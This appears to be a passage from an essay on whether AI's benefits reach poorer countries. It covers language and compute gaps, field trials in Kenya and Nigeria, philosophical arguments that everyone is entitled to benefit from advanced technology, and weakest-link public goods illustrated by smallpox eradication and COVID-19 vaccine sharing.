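Language affects both how well AI works and how much it costs. A language model reads text in fragments called tokens, which developers choose mostly to suit the languages in their training data. An English word may be one token, while a word of similar length in Burmese or Amharic takes many. In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found that the same passage could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Developers who pay by the token therefore pay more to serve some of the world's poorest people, although newer models have reduced the difference.

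AI models have improved quickly in languages with many readers. Microsoft reports that a 2023 OpenAI model answered 70% of questions on a standard general-knowledge test correctly in English and 50% in Japanese. On a harder test in 2025, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. GPT-5 was also much better in Korean than its predecessors, and use of AI in South Korea rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft attributes part of the growth in AI use in both countries to the language improvements. The timing is consistent with this, but Japan also introduced national AI policies in the same period, which may explain some of its growth.

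AI performs worse in smaller languages. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 scored 91% in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, which tens of millions of Nigerians speak. Most of Africa's roughly two thousand languages do not appear in such tests at all. Developers train models on digital text and recordings, which are scarce in many of these languages. Models also need data about local conditions. A model that writes perfect Hausa can still give useless farming advice if its training data included nothing about the soils and pests of northern Nigeria.

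### Who owns the computing power and builds the models

A person in Malawi can use a model that runs in Virginia, so countries don't need much computing power of their own to use AI. They do need it to train models, adapt them on a large scale, or keep a service running if a foreign supplier withdraws.

The United States and China host 86% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*. That figure includes ordinary data centres for websites and office software. For machines built specifically for AI, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing performance, China 15%, and all other countries the remaining 10%. The exact split is uncertain because the data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and China may conceal more of its machines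 than the United States does.

Cloud services, which rent out computing power, make up for some of this but have gaps of their own. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of Oxford University found in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) that the largest cloud companies have AI chips for rent in just over thirty countries. Researchers elsewhere can rent chips from abroad if they can pay in dollars, but American export rules restrict which countries may buy the best chips for themselves. In a survey of African AI practitioners by the United Nations Development Programme and Zindi, a network of African data scientists, only about 5% had the computing power they needed.

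Model-building is about as unequal. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models released by American institutions in 2024, 15 by Chinese ones and 3 by European ones. The share of people who use AI varies much less, by a ratio of 1.8. But although about a billion people now use AI, a few companies in two countries still decide what the models do. Microsoft's user counts are therefore little reassurance to anyone who hopes the spread of AI will protect against domination.

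### The World Bank's advice

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* takes this concentration as its starting point. A few companies control the best models, chips and data centres, and countries that rely on them risk dependence and tools that don't suit their needs. But because others have already paid to develop AI models, developing countries can customise existing ones without spending billions of dollars on new ones.

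The Bank arranges the options as three steps, each requiring more money, skill and infrastructure than the last. Countries can adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local languages, data and institutions, or advance the technology by building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them. The Bank recommends starting with adoption and expects the largest benefits from adaptation. It believes most countries can benefit without taking the third step.

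Much of the advice concerns what the Bank calls "small AI", low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones, even where power and internet access are unreliable. In Kenya, for example, the non-profit Jacaranda Health answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers by text message, so they need only a phone that can text. Jacaranda adapted Meta's free Llama model to Swahili and to the questions mothers send, rather than building a large model from scratch.

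Adaptation leaves a country dependent on a company abroad continuing to publish or sell a good model. The Bank therefore recommends designing national systems that work with several suppliers, so that a ministry can change models if one becomes expensive or disappears. This gives the country some bargaining power as long as it has several suppliers to choose from.

The World Bank is more optimistic about how fast AI is spreading than its evidence warrants. It says that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But these figures cover different groups of countries. Middle-income countries include China, India and Brazil and have about three quarters of the world's people, so half of the traffic was less than their share of the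 population. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024), by two of the Bank's own economists, Yan Liu and He Wang, found that low-income countries produced less than 1% of the traffic to generative AI tools, with about 9% of the world's population.

### What happened when people got the tools

The best evidence on whether AI helps its users comes from experiments, since user counts measure only adoption. Several of the more careful experiments took place in Africa.

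In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, tested a program called AI Consult. It ran in the background of the clinics' record system, checked clinicians' notes during visits and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Penda randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, by Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. In a sample of records rated by independent doctors, clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients in both groups were about equally likely to report feeling better, so the trial did not show that the program improved patients' health. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a good result.

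The program made little difference when Penda first switched it on. Clinicians who had it left serious warnings unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits. The notes of clinicians without it would have triggered such warnings about as often. The rate fell to about 20% weeks later, and only after Penda appointed colleagues to coach the clinicians using the program, measured how they responded to its signals and rewarded good use.

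In a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, teachers guided secondary-school pupils through English exercises with a GPT-4 chatbot in after-school sessions for six weeks. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues report in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) that pupils chosen by lottery for the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test than those not chosen. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of six weeks of additional teaching.

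In Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave half of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the other half a standard business guide. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024) found no average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well did about 15% better, while those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups asked for advice, but the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems. Equal access to the same tool increased the inequality between them, which suggests that wide access to AI may not equalise incomes by itself.

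### Does AI repeat the older pattern?

Comin and Mestieri found that newer technologies reached poor countries sooner, but that countries differed more in how intensively they used them. AI fits the first finding, since most countries had ChatGPT users within months of its release.

Whether AI fits the second half depends on how one measures use. Use per person is plainly lower in poorer countries. But Comin and Mestieri measured use relative to the size of the economy, and average income in the North is several times that in the South, even after adjusting for prices. The North's lead of 1.8 to 1 in the share of users is small by comparison. Similarly, Anthropic's figures show that where income per person is 1% higher, use of Claude is only about 0.7% higher. The South may be using more AI than one would expect for its income.

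That is a reason to doubt that AI use in poor countries is already shallow, but it doesn't refute the claim. Comin and Mestieri estimated the gap that remains in the long run, which requires decades of records and an adoption curve that has begun to flatten. Generative AI has about four years of records, and its use is still growing everywhere. User counts also omit how much AI each person uses, which may become more important. A question to a free chatbot costs a fraction of a cent in computing power, while an AI agent working for hours on a task can cost many dollars. As companies in rich countries hand more work to such agents, the number of users in rich and poor countries could converge while the gap in how much AI each person uses widens.

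## Is everyone entitled to benefit from advanced technology?

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps, which could deliver a baby when a birth had gone wrong. Without forceps, some doctors tried to break the mother's pubic bone, and caesarean sections often killed her. The Chamberlens kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, and hid it under the drapes even while they used it. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn demonstrated a similar device he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps became standard practice. In 1813 a visitor to the Chamberlens' old house in Essex found three pairs of the originals under the floorboards.

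Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast the Chamberlens with Volvo, whose engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959. Volvo patented the belt but let other carmakers use the design without paying. By current estimates it has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Forceps and seat belts are easy cases because they are protective technologies. Nobody can do much damage with a seat belt, so Volvo only had to weigh its own profits against the lives it could save. A company that publishes a dual-use technology also has to consider what the worst of its new users will do with it.

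### The claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend what they call the Central Claim, that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. A technology is "advanced" if it profoundly affects many parts of life and people can expect enormous value from it, provided they distribute and use it well. To "benefit" is to receive goods or services that one can actually enjoy. The struggling Kenyan business owners who did worse with an AI adviser had access to AI but did not benefit from it in this sense.

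The claim doesn't include a right to help govern the technology or settle how to control its risks, though the two philosophers think both matter. They work at Google DeepMind, one of the laboratories that would have obligations if they are right, but write in a personal capacity. They offer five arguments because they don't think any single argument establishes the whole claim.

### Human rights

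People have rights to basic goods such as food, health care and schooling. When a technology is the only way to secure one of these rights, as a drug may be during an epidemic, the need for it can override the owner's exclusive control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh extend this to cases where the technology is the best feasible way, even if it is not the only one.

They concede that most ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary for anyone's rights. But the decent minimum rises as technology advances. A right to health care could not include antibiotics in 1900, and now it does. If AI makes much better medicine and schooling cheap, people may acquire a right to those too.

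The main weakness of the argument is that once everyone has enough food, care and schooling, it gives nobody a claim to anything more. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this and rely on their other arguments to support further claims.

Unlike the others, this argument has some basis in law. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". *The Dawning of a Right* (Mancisidor, 2021) describes how the drafters chose those words. At one stage, a Chinese proposal replaced sharing in the "benefits" of science with sharing in scientific advancement itself. Cuba's delegation objected that not everyone is gifted enough to advance science, and the final text included both ideas. The Soviet delegation wanted the article to say that science must serve progress, democracy and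 peace. Other delegations distrusted what the Soviet Union meant by democracy, and the drafters voted down all three purposes.

Article 27 therefore contains nothing about keeping science safe, unlike an earlier Inter-American draft from 1945. That draft, quoted in *Codifying the human right to science* (Schabas, 2023), would have required states to protect citizens from uses of discoveries that create fear and unrest. It would also have required them to stop patents from becoming monopolies that shut people out of the benefits of science.

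Unlike the Declaration, the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) is a treaty. Its Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and obliges states to take steps towards the "diffusion of science". There is no deadline, because Article 2 has each state work towards the Covenant's rights progressively and within its available resources. Article 4 also lets states limit the rights by law for the general welfare. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind it.

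The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the Covenant, reads Article 15 broadly. According to its *General comment No. 25* (2020), the right covers scientific knowledge as well as products. It also includes taking part in decisions about the direction of science, which the Central Claim leaves out. States must give priority to applications that are critical to health and other basic rights. They may restrict risky applications, but only with the least restrictive measure that would work, and only if the burden does not outweigh the benefit. Under that test, a ban on exporting a vaccine would be very hard to defend, while a ban on selling software that designs pathogens would be fairly easy to defend. The committee also wants global regulation of AI and other emerging technologies, without requiring wider access first. Its comment is not binding, as Mazibrada,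 Plozza and Porsdam Mann note in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*.

### Beneficence

Most people accept that someone who can do enormous good without giving up much ought to do it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply this principle to the developers of advanced technology, who can often help billions of people by sharing its benefits. The principle is much weaker than consequentialism, the theory that people must always bring about the best outcome they can, so it should appeal to more readers. It also sets no upper limit on the good to be done, and it applies to any benefit, whether or not the recipient is poor.

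The obvious objection is that frontier AI costs billions of dollars to build, which is not a small cost. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should measure the cost against the gain, and that the gain is vast. This makes the principle far more demanding than it first seemed. Someone's life savings are small compared with the fifty lives they might save, but few people would call donating them a minor cost. Measuring costs this way brings back much of the consequentialism that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh set out to avoid.

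A better reply is that building a technology and sharing it have different costs. Once a model exists, answering one more question from a nurse in Malawi costs almost nothing. This argument is strong for cheap services like this, but weaker for AI agents that work for hours on a single task.

### The accident of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. No child chooses where to be born, and many people think it unfair for anyone to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Philosophers call this view luck egalitarianism. Since access to general-purpose technologies has strongly influenced which countries are rich, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people who control such technologies should use them to make life chances fairer.

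Followers of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick would answer that if nobody has wronged the child, nobody owes the child compensation for bad luck. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have no conclusive reply to this. They point out that fairness matters a great deal in ordinary moral life, and they add other grounds for the claim in case this one fails. For readers who share the intuition, the argument applies to every advanced technology for as long as birthplace affects people's prospects.

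### The tree of knowledge

Nobody invents anything from scratch. AI developers use logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out long ago, along with public universities, power grids and text that millions of people wrote. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this shared stock the global tree of knowledge and argue that it gives developers two obligations. The first is to give something back to the practice they draw on, because it exists for the common good. The second is to give a fair return to the people who contribute today, including teachers, taxpayers and miners.

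Nozick has an objection here too. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. He denied that enjoying the broadcasts from your window obliges you to give up a day when your turn comes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that AI developers, unlike the listener, actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. This seems a good answer to Nozick's example.

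It is harder to show that every person contributes. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2025) describes how lower- and middle-income countries supply minerals and low-paid, sometimes traumatic labour for AI, and may still miss out on its benefits. That gives the miners and data workers a strong claim, but the natural remedy is better pay and safer work for them, not a benefit for the whole world. A baby on a remote island has contributed nothing yet. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace who contributed what, so the fairest practical policy is to include everyone. This is a sensible policy, but it doesn't show that the baby has a claim. To support that claim, they also suggest that humanity owns the Earth's natural resources in common and deserves a return when companies use them.

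### The rules of the world economy

Many philosophers think that a state has to be just because it organises cooperation, backs its rules with force and shapes people's lives whether they agree or not. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy now does all of this through trade law, capital markets and sanctions. It also falls short of even modest standards of justice, since about 650 million people go hungry. Those who profit from an unjust system, or have the power to correct it, should help correct it, and technology companies fit both descriptions.

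The philosopher Thomas Nagel rejected the comparison with a state. In his view, full demands of justice arise only between people who live under one sovereign government, and towards everyone else we have humanitarian duties, such as preventing starvation. But even those duties would require a good deal in the world as it is, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't need to win the whole dispute. Their argument would lose force if trade and tax rules became fair. Until then, reforming those rules might do more for poor countries than sharing AI.

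### How much each person can claim

Everyone may well have a claim to benefit from advanced technology, but the five arguments make that claim far stronger for some people than for others. A farmer in Chad could appeal to all five. An accountant in Lyon has her basic needs met and was lucky in her birthplace, so her claim rests mostly on beneficence and the tree of knowledge.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that, in almost all cases in a world like today's, everyone has a claim to significant benefit from advanced technology. People don't all have to benefit equally, and inventors may keep more than others. They reject only a right to exclusive benefit, the kind the Chamberlens took for themselves. They are neutral about how the benefit is shared. A company could give a technology away, sell it at a price that doesn't keep people out, or share the profits. They doubt that markets alone can spread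 the benefit to everyone, because many places lack the infrastructure and companies design few products for the people there.

### Incentives, duties and cash

Many inventors will stop inventing without some reward. The Chamberlens' secrecy is partly an argument for patents, since a modern patent requires the inventor to publish the design and usually expires after twenty years. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights agrees that patents encourage research, but warns that they can price poor people out of essential medicines and steer money away from diseases that mainly affect the poor. It mentions the market entry reward as one remedy, a payment for a successful invention that doesn't depend on later sales.

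For AI, the conflict between rewarding developers and widening access is smaller than it looks. Developers earn most of their revenue from customers in rich countries, so they lose little by charging less where hardly anyone could pay $240 a year, as long as they can prevent resale. The incentive objection is a good reason not to make companies give everything away, but it doesn't show that they owe nothing.

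It is less clear who has the duty. Human rights law addresses states, and the UN human rights office's June 2026 report on digital technologies focuses on states' obligations, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026). The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wants states to regulate the multinational companies they control, including what those companies do abroad. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when governments fail, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help. But a duty of this kind leaves each company free to choose whom to help and how, so a girl in Chad may have a valid claim and nobody in particular to claim from.

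Another objection is that the girl's family might prefer money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that technology often has advantages over cash, citing the benefits of mobile phones in poor countries. But the cash they criticise is mostly aid between governments, which comes with conditions and distortions. Charities now send money directly to poor households by phone, with no conditions. In a Kenyan trial of these payments, Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro found that recipients ate better and owned more livestock. Given a choice between a year's chatbot subscription and $240, most families in Malawi would surely take the money.

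People can't spend cash on products that don't exist, though. A household with $240 can't pay a developer to train a model in its language or a laboratory to study a neglected disease. Spending on technology is better when development is expensive and millions of people can share the result, while cash is better when the product already exists and people have more urgent needs.

This objection does not defeat the Central Claim, because the claim allows payment in money. A fund that gave every adult a share of AI profits could satisfy it without giving anyone access to AI. The claim therefore gives only weak support to the access-first view, which depends on an entitlement to the technology itself.

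### Does the entitlement mean waiting?

Suppose everyone has a claim to the technology itself, but only some people can get it for now. Philosophers have discussed this case mainly in connection with drugs that might greatly extend human life. In *Collective suttee* (2004), John Davis considers a ban on developing such drugs on the grounds that the poor could not afford them. He compares the ban to burning widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, because it would stop some people from outliving others.

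This is a version of the levelling-down objection, which Derek Parfit made famous. It is hard to see how equality could justify making some people worse off when nobody becomes better off. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2018), Davis gives the example of organ transplants. There are too few organs for everyone who needs one, but no one proposes to ban transplants until there are enough. He thinks society should instead subsidise access as far as it can afford to, and adds that a ban might delay the treatment becoming cheap.

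This objection is strongest against the argument from the accident of birth, because withholding AI from everyone would remove one source of the inequality on which that argument is based. It does not apply to the arguments from human rights and beneficence, because those are about what people receive and a ban would give people nothing.

But levelling down assumes that people without the technology are no worse off because others have it. Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, denies this for life extension, arguing that a society in which the rich expect much longer lives than the poor would undermine poor people's moral agency, and that rich and poor would no longer share milestones in life. A similar worry applies to AI if firms that have it drive out firms that don't, or if a government uses it against a weaker neighbour. Restraint in such cases might benefit those without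 access, so it would not be levelling down. But the reason for restraint would be the harm to them rather than their unmet claim to a share.

In *Transhumanist Values*, Nick Bostrom (2003) defends using technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond their present limits. He sets three basic conditions for this project: global security, technological progress and wide access. He shares the access-first view's premise that everyone should ideally have this opportunity, but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes that wide access "does not argue for holding back" and, other things being equal, is a reason to move as fast as possible.

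He reasons that people can miss out because of when they live as well as where. About 150,000 people die every day, and each permanently loses the chance to use later technology. Delaying technology for the sake of inclusion therefore excludes everyone who dies in the meantime.

Suppose a treatment for ageing would reach rich countries at once and poor countries 30 years later. If governments hold it back from everyone for 30 years, people in poor countries get it no sooner and people in rich countries lose 30 years of access, which is pure levelling down. Now suppose governments use the delay to build clinics, so that everyone gets the treatment after 20 years. People in poor countries then get it 10 years sooner, and people in rich countries get it 20 years later. If four fifths of the world's people live in the poor countries, then for every five people, four gain a total of 40 years of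 access and one loses 20, so the delay does more good than harm.

Bostrom could reply that governments should release the treatment immediately and build the clinics anyway, which would be better for everyone. The case for waiting then depends on the political claim that rich countries will pay for the clinics only if they can't have the treatment first. That may be true in some cases, but it doesn't show that entitlement by itself requires waiting.

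Bostrom's argument holds only if other things are equal, and the best reply is that they may not be, because building a powerful technology sooner may also make it more dangerous. The 150,000 daily deaths come to about 55 million a year, or a little under 1% of the world's population in 2003. Even if the technology would prevent every one of those deaths, getting it a year earlier would on average kill more people than it saved if doing so raised the chance of killing everyone by one percentage point.

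This argument uses Bostrom's own ranking more than it refutes him, since he calls global security the most fundamental of his conditions and the one that is not negotiable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he weighs what people would lose through delay against the danger, counting only those already alive. The result depends mainly on how dangerous the technology is and how quickly researchers can make it safer, rather than on who has access to it.

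### What the claim leaves open about safety

The Central Claim covers only technologies from which people can expect great benefit, so nobody would be entitled to benefit from an AI system that was likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone therefore has to judge whether a system is safe enough before the entitlement applies, and the five arguments don't include a method for doing so.

Neither Gabriel and Kasirzadeh nor the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says how much danger to others would outweigh a person's claim to benefit from a technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe their case as *pro tanto*, meaning it gives a real reason that other reasons can override. They mention that developers may owe compensation to people they expose to risk, but compensation doesn't reduce the risk. The Committee would let the public decide, after open debate, which risks are acceptable,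 but the public could choose a reckless limit.

Even a very strong claim to a technology is little evidence that sharing it protects anyone else. A child has as good a claim to a tetanus vaccine as to a measles vaccine. But tetanus doesn't spread from person to person, so the tetanus vaccine protects only that child, while the measles vaccine also protects anyone the child might have infected.

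## When does everyone's safety depend on the least protected country?

A measles vaccine protects a child's neighbours as well as the child. The strongest argument for treating the spread of a technology as a strict precondition for safety applies the same reasoning to countries. If a danger that survives in one country can reach all the others, nobody is safe until the last country has protection. Some dangers work like this and many don't, depending on how countries' efforts combine.

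### Sum, weakest link and best shot

In economics, a public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from enjoying. Clean air is the usual example. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. Everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule, and as much as the largest under the best-shot rule.

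Suppose that countries A, B and C make efforts of 6, 3 and 1.

- Sum: they cut their carbon emissions by 6, 3 and 1 million tonnes. The total cut is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, and another million tonnes helps equally whoever cuts it.
- Weakest link: they share a low-lying island, and each builds the sea wall on its own coast, to heights of 6, 3 and 1 metres. A two-metre flood comes in through C and covers the whole island, so everyone's protection is min(6, 3, 1) = 1. If A builds higher, nothing changes.
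- Best shot: their laboratories develop vaccines that are 60%, 30% and 10% effective, and everyone can copy the best one. The result is max(60, 30, 10) = 60%. If C improves its vaccine to 20%, nothing changes.

Countries acting separately tend to provide too little of a public good even under the sum rule, because each can leave some of the work to the others. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall is worse under the best-shot rule, where each country would rather wait for another to pay for the research. The shortfall is much milder under the weakest-link rule, because a country that skimps on its wall floods its own land. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern when people played such games.

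A weakest link may still be too poor to do its part. Suppose raising the wall by a metre costs each country $3 billion and is worth $4 billion each to A and B, but only $2 billion to C. C won't build, so A and B would waste their money if they built. But if A and B pay C a little over $1 billion between them, C will build and all three will come out ahead, so A and B have a selfish reason to help. This is the best argument that rich countries need poor ones to have a technology, and disease eradication is its best real example.

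### The arithmetic of eradication

An infectious disease dies out when each case infects, on average, fewer than one other person. Epidemiologists write R0 for the number of people whom one case would infect if nobody were immune. If a fraction v of the population is immune and people mix at random, one case infects (1 − v) × R0 people. That number is below one when

v > 1 − 1/R0

A disease can't keep spreading once the share of people who are immune passes the herd immunity threshold, which is 1 − 1/R0. Most of the estimates of R0 for smallpox in *Extracting key information from historical data to quantify the transmission dynamics* lie between 3.5 and 7. With an R0 of 6, the threshold is 1 − 1/6, or 83.3%, so even within one country, a vaccine doesn't have to reach everybody.

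The average vaccination rate across countries is no use, however, because people mostly meet others from their own country. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett therefore uses a weakest-link rule for eradication, in which the lowest national vaccination rate has to reach the threshold.

If three countries of equal size vaccinate 95%, 95% and 60% of their people against smallpox, with a vaccine that always works, the average is 83.3%, right at the threshold. But in the third country each case infects 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 others, so the disease persists there. In the other two, each case infects only 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 others, so when a traveller brings smallpox in, the outbreak soon ends. Eradicating smallpox depends on the third country, but the other two are already fairly safe as long as they keep vaccinating.

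### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. The Soviet Union had eliminated it by 1936, and many rich countries had done so by mid-century, but in 1967 it still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in developing countries.

The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide eradication of smallpox to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1958. Other governments agreed by acclamation and then contributed very little. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013) gives the recollections of D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign that eventually succeeded. In 1966, after three days of debate, WHO's member states approved a ten-year plan with 60 votes, two more than it needed.

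The campaign relied on simple tools that worked in poor places. A freeze-dried vaccine could survive for more than a month at 37°C. A new forked needle used a quarter of the normal dose, and a vaccinator could learn to use it in 15 minutes and then vaccinate 500 people a day. But Henderson's team arranged independent tests and found that perhaps 80% or more of the vaccine intended for the programme in 1967 was seriously substandard. Not all of the programme's vaccine met the standard until 1973.

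The other half of the plan was to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it. In India, reports from clinics arrived too late, so 130,000 health workers periodically searched every village, and later every house. In Indonesia, searchers showed pupils a picture of a child with smallpox, because children aged 8 to 12 knew who in their village was ill. The number of countries where the disease still circulated fell from 31 in 1967 to five in 1973. The last natural case occurred in Merka, Somalia, in October 1977.

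Smallpox had to end in every country because travellers kept bringing it back. Botswana eliminated it and then caught it again from South Africa. Rich countries had already made themselves much safer from returning cases, but they had to keep vaccinating as long as the virus survived anywhere. Eradication let them stop, and in *Eradication versus control*, Barrett puts the saving for the United States at about $150 million a year. Stopping also spared people the vaccine's side effects, which killed a few in every million.

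The smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million. The Center for Global Development reports that international donors gave $98 million and the countries that still had smallpox paid $200 million. It also reports that the United States saves everything it contributed every 26 days. Barrett calculates that the United States would have gained fifty times what it spent even if it had paid all the international costs alone. Yet donors gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the first seven years. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett concludes that free riding should not have threatened the campaign in theory, yet the campaign very nearly failed for lack of money.

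The last countries in an eradication campaign may also have less reason than others to finish it. *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes that famine was a much bigger problem in Ethiopia than the mild form of smallpox that circulated there. In Somalia, officials hid cases until they became epidemics. Barrett adds that a country's own risk falls as its neighbours eliminate a disease, so it may prefer to stop short even when the world would gain a great deal from the last step. In that case, someone has to pay the country or put pressure on it.

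Smallpox was an unusually easy target. The campaign to eradicate polio began in 1988 and had spent $17 billion by 2019 without finishing, according to *Reply to*, a defence of eradication programmes. Measles kills far more children than polio, but rich countries can eliminate it at home. Barrett therefore regards money for controlling measles abroad as essentially aid, unless the aim is to eradicate the disease and stop vaccinating.

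### Would sharing COVID-19 vaccines have protected everyone?

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told member states in May 2021 that "no one is safe until everyone is safe." Rich countries bought most of the early vaccine anyway. *Redressing COVID-19 vaccine inequity amidst booster doses* reports that 36 countries had vaccinated less than a tenth of their people by January 2022.

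*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) simulates the pandemic in 152 countries to find out what sharing vaccines would have changed. In the most generous scenario, all countries pool their vaccine from the start of 2021 and divide it according to how many unvaccinated people each has. The total supply stays the same, every country vaccinates its oldest people first, and 80 to 90% of those eligible accept.

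If rich countries had shared vaccine and behaviour had not otherwise changed, the world would have had about 296 million fewer infections and 1.3 million (13%) fewer deaths by the end of 2021. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries and risen by 22% in high-income ones. In a second scenario, countries that give vaccine away also keep restrictions such as distancing for longer when infections rise, and global deaths fall by 37%, from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people. But part of that gain comes from the restrictions, which rich countries could have kept without sharing vaccine.

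Moore and colleagues conclude that sharing by need has "beneficial effects for all". Their own figures support this only if people in rich countries would have accepted months of extra restrictions, or if the benefits after 2021 were large enough to make up for the earlier deaths. Those later benefits depend on the model's assumption that new variants make the virus more contagious as the total number of people infected worldwide grows, following the pattern of 2020 and 2021. That pattern comes from only one pandemic, and the timing of a dangerous mutation is partly luck.

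If an infection in Berlin gives the virus roughly the same chance to mutate as one in Lagos, preventing variants follows the sum rule. Scientists first identified the Alpha variant in England, Delta in India and Omicron in southern Africa. More vaccine in the least protected country would have helped prevent variants, but so would fewer infections anywhere else.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all*, accounted for infected people travelling between regions, which Moore and colleagues did not. They found that vaccine-producing regions could reduce their own infections by sharing, but only after vaccinating at least 60% of their own people, and reliably only at about 80%. Sharing everything from the first day would have given Europe and Central Asia about 4% more infections. The study divides the world into seven regions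 and counts South Asia among the vaccine producers, so its results are weak evidence about the interests of any one rich country.

Rich countries protected themselves against COVID-19 while much of the world went without vaccines. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimate that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. They prevented 66 deaths per 10,000 people in high-income countries and 2.7 in low-income ones. Some of the difference reflects age, since older populations had more deaths to prevent. About 79% of the lives were saved by protecting vaccinated people directly rather than by lowering transmission.

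Vaccinating everyone might not have ended the pandemic either. Moore and colleagues assume that two fresh doses prevent 75% of infections and make those who still get infected 45% less contagious, though this protection fades within months. Before it fades, it cuts transmission to 0.25 × 0.55, or about 14%, of its normal level. If everyone on Earth had just been vaccinated, Delta, with an R0 of about 6, would have died out because each case would have infected only 0.8 others, but each case of Omicron, with an R0 of about 12, would have infected 1.65 others, even if Omicron had been no better than Delta at evading the vaccine.

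Taken literally, Tedros's slogan was false, though it was partly true of new variants, which could spread from any country to everyone else. It also understated how unfairly deaths would be distributed in 2021, because rich countries could make themselves much safer without waiting for poor ones. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* finds that more than half of the deaths in twenty poorer countries might have been avoided if those countries had vaccinated as fast as rich ones. Preventing those deaths was reason enough to share vaccines, whether or not sharing would have made anyone in Europe safer.

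### Sharing the vaccine, not the virus

The weakest-link argument applies to technologies that protect people. Vaccinating people in Somalia made them less likely to catch smallpox and pass it on, and nobody could use the vaccine to start an epidemic. Access to the virus itself, however, needed to be restricted. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, smallpox escaped from a university laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker. Other laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two official collections remained, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union.

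Both policies follow from the weakest-link rule. The smallpox campaign had to strengthen links that already existed, because every country had people who could catch the disease. A laboratory without the virus cannot leak it, so giving it a sample adds a new link, which can weaken the chain but never strengthen it. Sharing a dual-use technology can do both, strengthening the recipient's defences while adding another holder who could misuse it.

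Anyone who applies the vaccine slogan to AI therefore has to say which part of AI resembles a vaccine. A tool that only detects fraudulent messages comes close, but a general-purpose model doesn't, because it can write fraudulent messages as well as software to detect them.

### Which parts of AI safety are weakest-link goods?

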